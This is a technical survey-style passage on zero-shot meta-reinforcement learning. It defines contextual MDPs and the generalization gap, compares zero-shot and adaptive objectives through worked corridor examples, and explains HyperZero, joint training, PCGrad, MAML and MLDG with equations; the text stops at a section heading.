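# Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning: Training on Many Environments Without Adapting at Test Time

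## Background: training on many environments and testing on new ones

In zero-shot meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains by trial and error in several environments (levels of a game, simulated kitchens, versions of a robot arm with different weights) and must then act in new environments without learning from the rewards it gets there. Kenton, Filos and colleagues named the setting in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), where they studied whether agents avoid dangers they know from training when they face new levels. The setting matters wherever learning by trial and error during use would be expensive or harmful, as with a car on a public road or a controller that doses a patient.

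*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that reinforcement learning researchers traditionally used standard benchmarks, such as the Atari games, to score an agent in exactly the environment where it had trained. Supervised learning, by contrast, normally keeps test data separate from training data. Agents developed under the older practice often did badly after slight changes to their environment, and some failed when only the random seed that set the starting position changed.

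### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent's environment is in some *state*. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use as a test bed, the state includes the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin. The actions are moves and jumps, and reaching the coin earns a reward. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as a camera image, and the process is then called *partially observable*.

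The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π, which gives each action a probability in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. One run from a starting state to an end is an *episode*. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

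Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so the goal of training is to increase the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that maps data from past episodes to a policy. Meta-learning depends on this view, because a machine can learn a function.

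### Contexts: one game, many levels

A single Markov decision process describes a single environment. Kirk and colleagues describe many related environments with a *contextual Markov decision process*, which adds a set of contexts and a probability distribution over them. The context determines which environment the agent is in. It can set the starting states, the rewards, how actions change the state, and what the agent sees, but not which actions are available. The context may change only between episodes.

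Procgen, a suite of games that OpenAI built for this kind of research and that includes CoinRun, is the standard example. A program generates its levels, and one number, the level's seed, completely determines the result. The seed is the context. Each game is one contextual process, and each seed picks out one level, which is to say one environment. (The meta-learning literature mostly says "task" where this text says "environment".)

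However, a seed's value does not describe the level it generates. Seeds 17 and 18 do not produce more similar levels than seeds 17 and 4,000 do, and a researcher cannot use seeds to select levels that differ in only one respect. Other benchmarks use a list of parameters as the context. In the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems with visual clutter, the parameters set properties such as object colors and camera angle, so a researcher can change one and keep the rest fixed.

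A new context can change the reward function, the physics or the starting state, and the agent has to cope with different things in each case. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a smart thermostat that learns to hold a house at 22°C. Lowering the target to 18°C changes the reward function but leaves the physics the same, while moving the thermostat to an office building with the original target changes only the physics. Kenton and colleagues studied a narrower case in which environments differ only in their starting state, meaning the layout of the level.

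The agent may or may not be told its context. A thermostat can read its target temperature, but a robot usually cannot observe the friction of the floor directly. When the context is hidden, the agent lacks information relevant to choosing its actions, even if it observes everything else. Beck and colleagues describe meta-reinforcement learning as this case, where the environment's identity is a hidden part of the state and the agent has to infer it from experience.

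### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap between them

Splitting the contexts into a training set and a test set makes it possible to measure generalization. In the standard Procgen protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels and is then tested on levels drawn from the full distribution of seeds. Kenton and colleagues draw both sets from one distribution and keep them disjoint, as one would split photographs for an image classifier.

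The quantity to maximize is the expected return on the test contexts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[R(\pi, c)\big]$$

R(π, c) stands for the expected return of policy π in the environment that context c fixes, and the average runs over the distribution of test contexts. The training algorithm never sees this number. It can only raise the same average over the training contexts and hope that the test average follows. The *generalization gap* measures how far that hope fails:

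$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[R(\pi, c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[R(\pi, c)\big]$$

In a made-up example, agent A averages 9 on the training levels and 6 on the test levels, a gap of 3, while agent B averages 6 and 5.5, a gap of 0.5. A does better on the test levels, but Kirk and colleagues argue that someone about to deploy an agent in a further setting might reasonably prefer B, because its training performance better predicts its later performance. They want the gap reported alongside the test return, never instead of it, because an agent that acts at random will tend to have a gap of zero.

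In Procgen, the 200 training levels are a fair sample of the test levels. This is rarely true in robotics, where the training contexts are settings of a simulator and the test context is a physical machine that no setting matches exactly. The common response is *domain randomization*, which means training on environments whose features are drawn at random from chosen ranges. In Jeen's example, the simulator has free parameters for a robot arm's mass, length and friction, and new values are drawn for every episode. A policy that does well across all the draws cannot rely on any one value of the friction. According to Kirk and colleagues, a wide enough spread of simulated contexts makes it more likely that the real one is close to something in training. Someone still has to choose the ranges, and the method needs a simulator that roughly resembles the world. Jeen considers this need for a simulator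 the main drawback, because none exists for many real problems.

### Learning to learn: the inner and outer loops

Domain randomization produces one policy meant to work in every environment. Meta-reinforcement learning is more ambitious. It uses the many environments to learn all or part of the algorithm that finds a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses an algorithm that people designed.

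This gives two nested processes. The *inner loop* adapts the agent to one environment by using its experience there to produce a suitable policy. The *outer loop* trains the inner loop across environments. It samples an environment, runs the inner loop in it, and uses the returns of the resulting policies to improve the inner loop. A *trial* consists of all the episodes that an agent spends in one environment.

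Beck and colleagues use the example of a robot chef to explain why it helps to train on many environments. Every kitchen has a different layout, and some of what the chef needs is hidden in drawers and cupboards. Training from scratch in each customer's kitchen would take too long, and an untrained robot's random behavior could be dangerous. If the robot were trained in a single kitchen and then fine-tuned in the customer's, the first stage would not prepare it for the second. Meta-training uses many kitchens and rewards the robot for how well it does *after* adapting, so it can learn to open every cabinet when it arrives, or to focus on whatever is unusual about the kitchen.

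Meta-learning needs far more data than ordinary training because the outer loop has to train a whole learning procedure, often over many environments. The resulting procedure is also suited to the environments it was trained on and may work less well in others. Beck and colleagues therefore see the best case for meta-learning where an agent must adapt often, since training once on a lot of data then lets it adapt many times with little data.

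### Where the phrase comes from

The term "zero-shot meta-RL" entered this literature through a remark by Kenton and colleagues at the end of their review of related work. They note that their approach is connected to meta-learning and mention two families of methods that learn from multiple environments. Gradient-based methods adapt the network's weights to a new environment through further training, while recurrent methods store what they have learned about it in the network's memory. Kenton and colleagues describe their own approach as the zero-shot version, in which agents train on multiple environments but "do not adapt based on test environment reward signals".

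They give no formal definition of the term and cite no source for it. Their agents are standard deep reinforcement learning agents, with some additions for safety, that train on more than one level. The agents run no inner loop at test time, so they are not meta-learners in the sense of the previous section. The setting shares only the outer loop with meta-learning, in that agents train across a collection of environments to prepare for new ones. Readers who know meta-learning may find the name nearly contradictory, and Jeen in fact separates zero-shot generalization from meta-reinforcement learning by the number of practice episodes allowed in the test environment, which is none for the former and typically several for the latter.

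### Four meanings of "zero-shot"

The word "shot" comes from few-shot classification, in which a model learns to recognize a new class from a handful of examples, called shots. Reinforcement learning has no obvious equivalent, because an agent's experience comes as steps, rewards and episodes, and any of these could count as a shot. Different authors use different definitions.

Kenton and colleagues remark only that the agent must not learn from test rewards, so it might still adjust to what it sees in a new environment. Their experiments are stricter, since each agent gets a single episode in an unseen environment and does no learning at all.

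Under Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot generalization, the agent may not train on the test environments or receive data from them beforehand, and its score is the expected return within one episode. The definition doesn't restrict what the agent does within that episode, so it allows *in-episode adaptation*. For example, a network with memory can change its behavior after the first hundred steps based on what it has observed, which may include the rewards so far.

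Beck and colleagues write K for the number of episodes at the start of a trial in which the agent may explore freely because returns do not yet count. In their zero-shot case, K = 0, so every episode counts from the first step. With free episodes, the robot chef should search the whole kitchen before cooking anything, but with K = 0 it does better to look for utensils while the water boils. The trial may still run for many episodes, and the agent learns from its rewards throughout, which Kenton and colleagues exclude in their remark.

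"Zero-shot RL" is also the name of a separate research area. Jeen, following Touati and colleagues, defines the problem formally. The agent first trains on a fixed collection of recorded transitions without rewards. At test time it receives a reward function, for instance as up to 10,000 states labeled with their rewards, and must produce a policy for it without further planning or learning. In the leading methods, a simple regression on those labeled states yields a vector that summarizes the new goal, and the trained network takes this vector as an extra input. Touati and colleagues reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods that had trained in full on each goal. The agent needs no further training at test time, but it does need data about the new goal. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), who work on such agents under the name "behavior foundation models", remark in *Meta-Reinforcement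 Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that zero-shot RL is "by design, unsuited to zero-shot generalization", which requires a good first attempt with no prior data.

The definitions come apart on quite ordinary agents:

| Agent at test time | Kenton and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Beck and colleagues (K = 0) | "Zero-shot RL" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network without memory, one episode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
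| Network whose memory takes in rewards, one episode | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same network over ten episodes, all of which count | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent that receives reward-labeled states before its first episode | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

From here on, this report uses "zero-shot" as Kenton and colleagues do, to mean that an agent trains on several environments and acts in new ones without learning from the new environments' rewards. *Adaptive* meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to improve quickly from experience in a new environment. An agent with memory still counts as zero-shot if the memory responds only to what the agent observes. Memory that also takes in rewards rules this out, even if the agent's weights never change and it gets only one episode.

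## How zero-shot and adaptive meta-reinforcement learning differ

Zero-shot and adaptive agents can train on the same environments. They differ at test time in which episodes count toward the score and what an agent may carry from one episode to the next.

### The two objectives

In adaptive meta-reinforcement learning, Beck and colleagues score an inner loop by the returns that its policies earn during a trial. With the episodes of a trial numbered from 0, their objective is

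$$J_{\text{adaptive}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\dots,\tau_{H-1}}\Big[\sum_{h=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_h) \;\Big|\; f_\theta, c\Big]\Big]$$

Here c is the context and p is its distribution. The function f_θ is the inner loop, and the outer loop trains its weights θ. Before each episode, or in some methods before each step, f_θ produces a policy from everything the agent has experienced in the trial so far. The record of episode h is τ_h, and its return is G(τ_h). H, the *task horizon*, is the number of episodes in the trial. K, the *shot*, is the number of episodes at the start whose returns don't count toward the objective.

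The zero-shot objective is simpler:

$$J_{\text{zero-shot}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[G(\tau) \mid \pi, c\big]\big]$$

Zero-shot meta-reinforcement learning uses the same policy π in every environment and scores it on one episode in each. If the agent stays in an environment for three episodes, it begins each one exactly as it began the first, so its expected total return is three times J_zero-shot.

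When K = 0 and H = 1, the adaptive objective also covers a single episode, and the two formulas are nearly the same. The remaining difference is that f_θ may use rewards received during that episode, while a zero-shot policy in Kenton and colleagues' sense may not.

### A goal on the left or the right

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and it stays there for the whole trial. Each episode is long enough to walk to only one end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and reaching the other end earns 0. The agent can't see from the middle which end has the goal.

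A zero-shot agent can do no better than guess a side, so its expected return is 0.5 per episode and 1.5 over three. An adaptive agent also has to guess in the first episode, but either outcome reveals where the goal is. It then gets a return of 1 in each of the remaining two episodes, for an expected total of 2.5. If the first episode doesn't count (K = 1, H = 3), the adaptive agent's expected total is 2, the maximum possible.

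Small changes to the game remove this advantage:

| Version of the game | Zero-shot agent expects | Adaptive agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, three episodes, all count | 1.5 of 3 | 2.5 of 3 |
| Hidden goal, first of three episodes free | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Hidden goal, one episode only | 0.5 of 1 | 0.5 of 1 |
| Hidden goal, three episodes, no sign of success or failure | 1.5 of 3 | 1.5 of 3 |
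| Visible goal, three episodes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden goal, three episodes, each long enough to try both ends | 3 of 3 (with memory) | 3 of 3 |

Adaptation across episodes, then, can help only if the context is hidden, the agent gets another attempt, and it learned something about the context from its earlier attempts. How much it learns can vary. If the agent receives a report of success or failure that is wrong one time in four, an ideal adaptive agent scores 2 on average over the three episodes, halfway between the 1.5 it would get by guessing and the 2.5 it would get with reliable reports.

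In the bottom row the goal is hidden, and the zero-shot agent still succeeds in every episode. It walks to the left end and, if the goal isn't there, walks to the right. It has to repeat this search each time because it keeps no information from earlier episodes, but each episode is long enough for the search. The adaptive agent would score higher again if slower successes earned less. For example, if reaching the goal on the second try were worth only 0.8, the zero-shot agent would average 0.9 per episode, or 2.7 over three episodes, while the adaptive agent would average 2.9 over the three because it only has to search once.

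Kenton and colleagues built a gridworld called Reveal that resembles this long corridor. The agent at first sees only part of a 5×5 map, and it uncovers more through a 3×3 view as it moves. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at any point within 50 steps and −1 for stepping onto lava. Fifty steps should normally be enough to search 25 cells, so when an agent does badly in Reveal, the lack of a second episode is probably not the reason.

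### What free episodes do to exploration

In the plain corridor, K doesn't affect how the agent explores, because guessing is the best first move either way. K matters when exploring means giving up immediate reward. For example, suppose the end without the goal has a pit, with a penalty of 3 for walking there, and the middle has a small prize that is always worth 0.6. In each episode, the agent can take the prize or walk to one end.

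If all three episodes count, an agent that explores first expects −1 from the first episode (the average of 1 and −3) and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 1. Taking the prize three times yields 1.8, so the best adaptive agent never explores. If the first episode is free, a fall into the pit doesn't count, and exploring yields 2 over the other two episodes, against 1.2 for the prize. The best agent then heads straight for one of the ends. Exploring also becomes worthwhile with K = 0 if the trial is longer than five episodes, because the agent has more episodes in which to use what it finds.

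Beck and colleagues point out that a free period allows an agent to take more risks. The period is free only in the sense that the training objective doesn't count its rewards. The agent trained with K = 1 still falls into the pit half the time, and if its first episode is counted, it averages 1 over the three episodes, less than the agent that never explores. A designer who sets K above 0 assumes that early failures do little harm, which is reasonable for a simulator but much less so for a car.

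These numbers are all for perfectly trained agents. A perfect adaptive agent's expected return is never lower than a zero-shot agent's, because it could ignore what it learns. Real adaptive agents can do much worse. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), leading methods that train one policy to maximize the return of a whole sequence of episodes can end up with a low return however long they train. The corridor with the pit suggests how this might happen, even in trials long enough for exploring to increase the total return. Early in training, the agent has not yet learned to use what it discovers, so exploring only brings the expected loss of 1. Training may then eliminate exploration before the agent learns to benefit from it. The paper proposes training one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combining them only after training.

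The same difficulty arises when rewards in the first episode don't count. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) acknowledges that training exploration and exploitation together can in principle find the best strategy, but describes the optimization as hard. Grigsby and colleagues note that in some methods the designer sets the balance between the two by hand. In others, the policy has to learn it. A zero-shot agent may still need to search within an episode, but it doesn't need to gather information for later episodes.

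### When one policy can be best everywhere

Adaptation has nothing to add where a single policy is already the best one in every environment. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that researchers should design benchmarks so that such a policy exists. Their principle requires a policy π* for which

$$R(\pi^*, c) = \max_{\pi} R(\pi, c) \quad \text{for every training and test context } c$$

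In supervised learning, we can assume that one function can get every answer right, because no photograph has to count as a dog in one part of the data and a cat in another. In reinforcement learning, whether one policy can act optimally in every environment depends on what changes between environments and what the agent can see. New background textures in CoinRun don't change the best action. Neither does a different starting position, provided the agent can see where it is.

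In many tasks built on MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, the agent observes only the position and velocity of each joint, so it can't infer the strength of gravity from a single observation. A network without memory must therefore choose the same action for a given observation under low and high gravity, even though the best actions differ.

The corridor makes it possible to put a number on what such a violation costs. A policy that always goes left is perfect in half of the environments, and one that always goes right is perfect in the other half, but no single policy averages more than 0.5. *Regret* is the return of the best policy for an environment minus the return that the agent gets there. The lowest average regret that a single policy can have is

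$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\max_{\pi} R(\pi, c)\big] - \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[R(\pi, c)\big]$$

This is never negative, and it is zero when the principle holds. In the corridor it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per episode. The zero-shot agent loses this amount in all three episodes and the adaptive agent loses it once, which explains the whole difference between 1.5 and 2.5.

A violation also makes the generalization gap misleading. An agent that trains only in corridors with the goal on the left learns to go left. It scores 1 in training and 0.5 on the test corridors, a gap of 0.5. If it trains on both kinds, the gap disappears, but only because the training score drops to 0.5 while the test score stays the same. Irpan and Song expect something like this whenever the principle fails. They expect an agent with few training environments to learn what is best in some of them and ignore the others, and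 its policy to move toward an average that performs poorly as more are added. Where the principle holds, at least one policy would do well in both the training and test environments, though training isn't guaranteed to find it.

Irpan and Song concede that an average policy may be good enough in practice for someone who wants robustness more than the best result in each environment. In an experiment by Grigsby and colleagues, averaging made a simulated humanoid robot worse in familiar conditions but considerably better in unfamiliar ones. The robot's controllers were trained to follow recorded human motions while wind and gravity varied. On the in-distribution test, a controller trained without these disturbances had a tracking error of 117, and one trained across their full range had an error of 133. Under dynamics outside the training range, the errors were 195 and 152, respectively. When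 the second controller also received a running estimate of the current dynamics, its errors fell to about 122 on the first test and 146 on the second, which suggests that much of its extra error in familiar conditions came from lacking information about which environment it was in.

That is close to the remedy Irpan and Song recommend, which is to give the policy whatever information it needs to predict the best action. The policy can take the hidden parameter as an input, or it can take some of its recent history, as Atari agents usually do when they receive the last four frames instead of one. History works for gravity because the policy can infer gravity from a few steps of movement. It does not help in the original corridor, where the agent has to commit to an action before it has any history.

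Most research on zero-shot generalization has focused on the easier cases. Of the 55 sets of environments that Kirk and colleagues cataloged, 42 vary the state and 29 vary what the agent observes, while only 20 vary the reward function and 19 the dynamics. The agent can often see changes in the state or in its observations (though not always, as Reveal shows), and a single policy has the best chance of being optimal in every environment when the changes are visible.

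### Adjusting within an episode

Researchers disagree about how to distinguish zero-shot from adaptive agents when a policy can use its history. Kirk and colleagues allow a zero-shot agent to make any adjustment within the single scored episode. In their view, most meta-reinforcement learning fails the zero-shot condition only because it assumes several episodes in the test environment. Kenton and colleagues base the distinction on whether the agent learns from rewards.

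Neither definition depends on whether the network's weights may change at test time. PAD, a method from Hansen and colleagues, keeps updating the policy's internal representations during the test episode. Its training signal is self-supervised, drawn from the agent's own observations and actions, and needs no reward. PAD therefore satisfies the remark that Kenton and colleagues use to define their setting, although it would break the stricter no-learning rule of their experiments. RL², a recurrent method, does not fit that definition because it feeds rewards into its memory, even though its weights stay fixed. Both methods meet Kirk and colleagues' definition if a single episode is scored.

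How much an agent loses by ignoring rewards at test time depends on what varies between environments. If the physics varies, the agent can infer it from how things move. Yu and colleagues (discussed by Irpan and Song, and by Kirk and colleagues) first trained a policy that received the true physical parameters as an input. They then trained a second network to estimate those parameters from recent states and actions, without rewards, and used its estimates at test time. An unknown goal is harder to infer, because often only the reward reveals it. This is why Beck and colleagues include the previous reward in what the agent observes when they describe meta-reinforcement learning as a problem with a hidden state. Kenton and colleagues vary only the layout, so their agents lose little by not learning from rewards at test time.

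The distinction is also less sharp than it seems, because a zero-shot agent and an adaptive one can behave identically. Suppose that in the long corridor example, the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal. If an agent without access to its rewards reaches the left end and the episode continues, it can infer that the goal is on the right. It would have learned no more from seeing a reward of zero. This agent is zero-shot under the definition of Kenton and colleagues. If it instead receives the reward as an input and learns to turn around because the reward is zero, it is no longer zero-shot.

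This favors Kirk and colleagues' version, since episodes are easy to count. The case for excluding rewards is more practical, because rewards during training usually come from a simulator or a scoring program, and a deployed agent may have neither. An agent that needs rewards to adjust could not then improve on its first guess. In a dangerous environment, the most informative reward may also be the one the agent receives when it has an accident.

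### Telling the agent its context

In *multi-task* reinforcement learning, the agent receives a correct description of the environment it is in. In the corridor, for example, the word "left" as an extra input is as useful as a visible goal. Beck and colleagues regard multi-task learning as an easier version of meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent doesn't have to identify its environment or explore to do so. For the same reason, when a multi-task agent generalizes to a new environment, it always does so zero-shot.

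Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022), in *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what an agent can do when given a good description of its environment. A *hypernetwork* is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Theirs, HyperZero, takes the parameters of an environment and produces a complete policy for it. The experiments simulate a cheetah, a two-legged walker and a finger that spins an object. One parameter sets the agent's target speed, which changes the reward, and another sets the length of the torso or finger, which changes the physics.

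A standard algorithm first trains a separate agent on each setting for a million steps, and ten runs by each finished agent go into a data set. The cheetah has 40 speed settings, from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.5, excluding zero. The hypernetwork then trains on 85% of the settings. It receives a setting's parameters and generates a policy and an estimate of future returns, and training adjusts its weights to bring both closer to those of the agent trained on that setting. An extra term in the training objective keeps the estimates of future returns consistent from one step to the next. For each setting in the remaining 15%, the hypernetwork generates a policy from the parameters alone, and that policy is scored on its first run.

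HyperZero beat every method that Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared it with, on all three bodies, and in many cases came close to an agent trained in full on the new setting. It clearly outperformed an ordinary policy network that received the same parameters as additional inputs and trained on the same data with the same objectives, so knowing the context cannot explain all of HyperZero's advantage. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues suspect that a hypernetwork learns how whole policies vary with the parameters, while the ordinary network learns only how single actions vary.

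The HyperZero paper also reports better results than two adaptive methods, MAML and PEARL, both without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning them on near-optimal runs from the new setting. The test without fine-tuning is a little unfair to MAML, a gradient-based method whose simplest objective has K = 1 and H = 2. That objective gives no credit for the first episode, so there is no reason to expect MAML to do well in it. PEARL had to infer the context, which HyperZero was given.

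These results depend on conditions that are hard to meet outside a simulator. The method requires training a near-optimal agent for every training setting and knowing the exact parameters of the new one. The test settings were also drawn at random from an evenly spaced grid, so most of them lay between settings the hypernetwork had already seen. The results are therefore evidence that it can interpolate, but little evidence of how it would perform at speeds or body lengths outside that range.

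The description also has to be informative. If each kitchen in the robot chef's training were identified only by a number, Beck and colleagues' argument implies that a new kitchen's number would be useless to the robot, much like the seed of a new Procgen level. An adaptive agent could still learn about the kitchen by looking in the drawers. In real applications, the agent often receives only part of the context. In Kirk and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, the car is given its destination but may have to infer how the road surface affects its handling.

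## Gradient-based methods: learning weights from many environments

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which changes its weights to lower a *loss*. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so each update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. In reinforcement learning, the loss can be the negative expected return. Each training environment gives its own gradient, and gradient-based methods differ mainly in how they combine these gradients.

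### Joint training

Joint training takes the average. It minimizes the mean loss over the N training environments,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_i for the loss in environment i. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Each update therefore runs the current policy in several environments, estimates a gradient from the episodes in each, and takes one step along the average.

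Joint training is the most direct approach to the zero-shot objective because it scores the weights exactly as the agent will use them. Domain randomization works this way, and *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) describes the finished policy as a "zero-shot decision-maker" that needs no practice episodes. But according to *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025), domain randomization generally offers no theoretical guarantee about performance in environments missing from training, except under strict assumptions about how the environments are built.

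Following the average gradient can also improve one environment while making another worse. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) defines a *gradient conflict* as a negative cosine similarity between two gradients, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. Suppose a network has two weights, and the best direction to move them is (4, 1) for environment A and (−1, 1) for environment B. The average is (1.5, 1). A small step in that direction improves performance on A but worsens it on B, because A's larger gradient dominates the average.

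PCGrad, a method from Yu and colleagues, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. In this example, the corrected average is about (1.1, 1.8), which improves performance in both environments. However, *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) points out that methods of this kind must compute and store a separate gradient for every environment.

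How much gradient conflicts matter probably depends on the problem. In reinforcement learning for language models, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that conflicts limit training across several domains, while *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds that the gradients of different tasks are nearly at right angles and so interfere little. PCGrad addresses how well an agent learns its training environments, but an agent that learns all of them without conflict could still fail in a new one.

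### MAML: weights that are good after a step

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, changed what training optimizes. Their method, MAML, looks for starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps lead to a good policy in whichever environment the agent is in. With a single inner step, one round of training goes like this:

1. Sample a batch of environments. The experiments with simulated running robots used 40 at a time.
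2. Run the policy with the starting weights θ in each environment, for 20 episodes in most of those experiments, and estimate the gradient of the loss there.
3. Take a separate step for each environment, which gives it its own adapted weights: θ′_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ). The step size α was 0.1.
4. Run each adapted policy in its own environment to collect new episodes.
5. Change θ so that the losses of the *adapted* policies fall, then discard the adapted weights and start again.

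The fifth step is the unusual one. The loss depends on θ′_i, but training has to change θ, so it needs to know how a change in the starting weights would alter the weights after the step. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta'_i) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_i(\theta'_i)$$

The last factor is the ordinary gradient at the adapted weights. Multiplying it by the factor in brackets, which is the derivative of the inner step, gives the gradient with respect to the initial weights. I is the identity matrix, and ∇²L_i is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change.

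Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so a first-order version of MAML omits them. On a standard image classification test with one example per class, Finn and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy with the first-order version and 48.7% with full MAML, and the first-order version made the network's computations about a third faster. They did not report the same comparison for reinforcement learning.

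The starting policy's own loss, L_i(θ), appears nowhere in what MAML minimizes. The second step does run the starting policy, but only to find out which way to adapt. For a small α, a first-order approximation shows what this implies:

$$L_i\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big) \approx L_i(\theta) - \alpha\,\|\nabla L_i(\theta)\|^2$$

A low loss before adaptation helps, and so does a steep gradient, because a step down a steeper slope reduces the loss more. MAML can therefore learn a starting policy that performs worse before adaptation but improves faster. Finn and colleagues describe this as making the loss as sensitive as possible to changes in the weights. As the step size α shrinks toward zero, the gradient term disappears and MAML becomes joint training.

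In one MAML experiment, a simulated cheetah had to run either forward or backward, and the correct direction could be inferred only from the reward. The average return was −51 before adaptation, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three. No zero-shot policy could have done well on this task, for the same reason as in the corridor with a hidden goal. The starting score alone therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from MAML's objective and how much from the hidden direction.

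### A worked example with one weight

A smaller problem isolates the effect of the objective. Let the network have a single weight θ, and let there be two environments with losses of the form

$$L_i(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_i\,(\theta - c_i)^2$$

Here c_i is the best weight for environment i, and a_i sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of c_i. The first environment has a = 1 and c = 0, and the second has a = 3 and c = 1. The inner step size is 0.25.

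Joint training finds the weight where the two gradients cancel, θ + 3(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.75. The steeper environment pulls the weight closer to its own optimum.

For MAML, the important fact is how far one step goes. The gradient is a_i(θ − c_i), so a step multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − 0.25a_i. In the first environment a quarter of the error disappears and 0.75 of it remains. In the second, three quarters disappears and only 0.25 remains. The loss after the step is

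$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75)^2\,\theta^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}(0.25)^2\,(\theta - 1)^2$$

and it is lowest where 0.5625θ + 0.1875(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.25. MAML starts near the optimum of the environment where adaptation is slow, because a single step repairs most of the error in the other one.

| Method | θ | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.164 |
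| First-order MAML | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| MAML | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.070 |

MAML's final loss is less than half that of joint training, but its loss before adaptation is more than twice as high. An agent should therefore start from MAML's weight of 0.25 only if it can take the adaptation step, and otherwise keep joint training's 0.75. No other weight could beat joint training before adaptation in these two environments, because joint training minimizes their summed loss. A gradient method built for zero-shot use can improve on joint training only in environments outside the training set.

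### MLDG: holding out environments during training

*Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) adapts MAML into such a method, called MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalization). In reinforcement learning, the paper uses "domain" to mean an environment that shares its reward function with the others but differs in its physics or in what the agent observes. The agent gets no trial runs in a test environment, with or without rewards.

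MLDG rehearses the move to new environments. At each update it splits the training environments at random, for instance six into four and two. It runs the policy in the four and computes a trial step from the results, as MAML does. It then runs the updated policy in the *other two*, which did not contribute to the step. With F for the average loss in the first group and G for the average loss in the held-out group, training minimizes

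$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)\big)$$

where β sets the weight of the held-out group. There are two differences from MAML. The objective includes F(θ), the loss before any step, and the step has to help in environments other than the ones that produced it. After training, the agent uses θ itself and never takes the trial step again.

A first-order expansion shows what the second term rewards. For any point x close to θ, G(x) ≈ G(θ) + G′(θ)·(x − θ). Putting x = θ − αF′(θ) turns the objective into

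$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta)$$

The first two terms are joint training with weights on the two groups. The third is the dot product of their gradients, which equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Because this term has a minus sign, it lowers the objective when moving the weights in roughly the same direction would improve both groups. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary joint training can make progress by concentrating on whichever environment is easiest, while MLDG favors a path along which the environments' gradients point in similar directions. In the same expansion for MAML, the corresponding term was the squared length of a *single* environment's gradient. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) makes the same distinction between methods that match gradients within a task and methods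 that match them across domains.

The agreement term can't rank policies that are each the best possible in every training environment, because all the gradients are zero there, and so is their dot product. It can only influence which of these policies training reaches, by changing the path training takes. When no policy is best in every environment, the term can push the weights in odd directions. In the example with one weight, the two gradients are opposed everywhere between 0 and 1, and most strongly at 0.5, so the term pushes the weight away from 0.5. Holding out each environment in turn, with β = 1, moves the weight from joint training's 0.75 to about 0.88 and raises the summed loss from 0.375 to 0.409. Experiments are needed to show whether giving up some training performance improves performance in new environments.

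### Poles and hills

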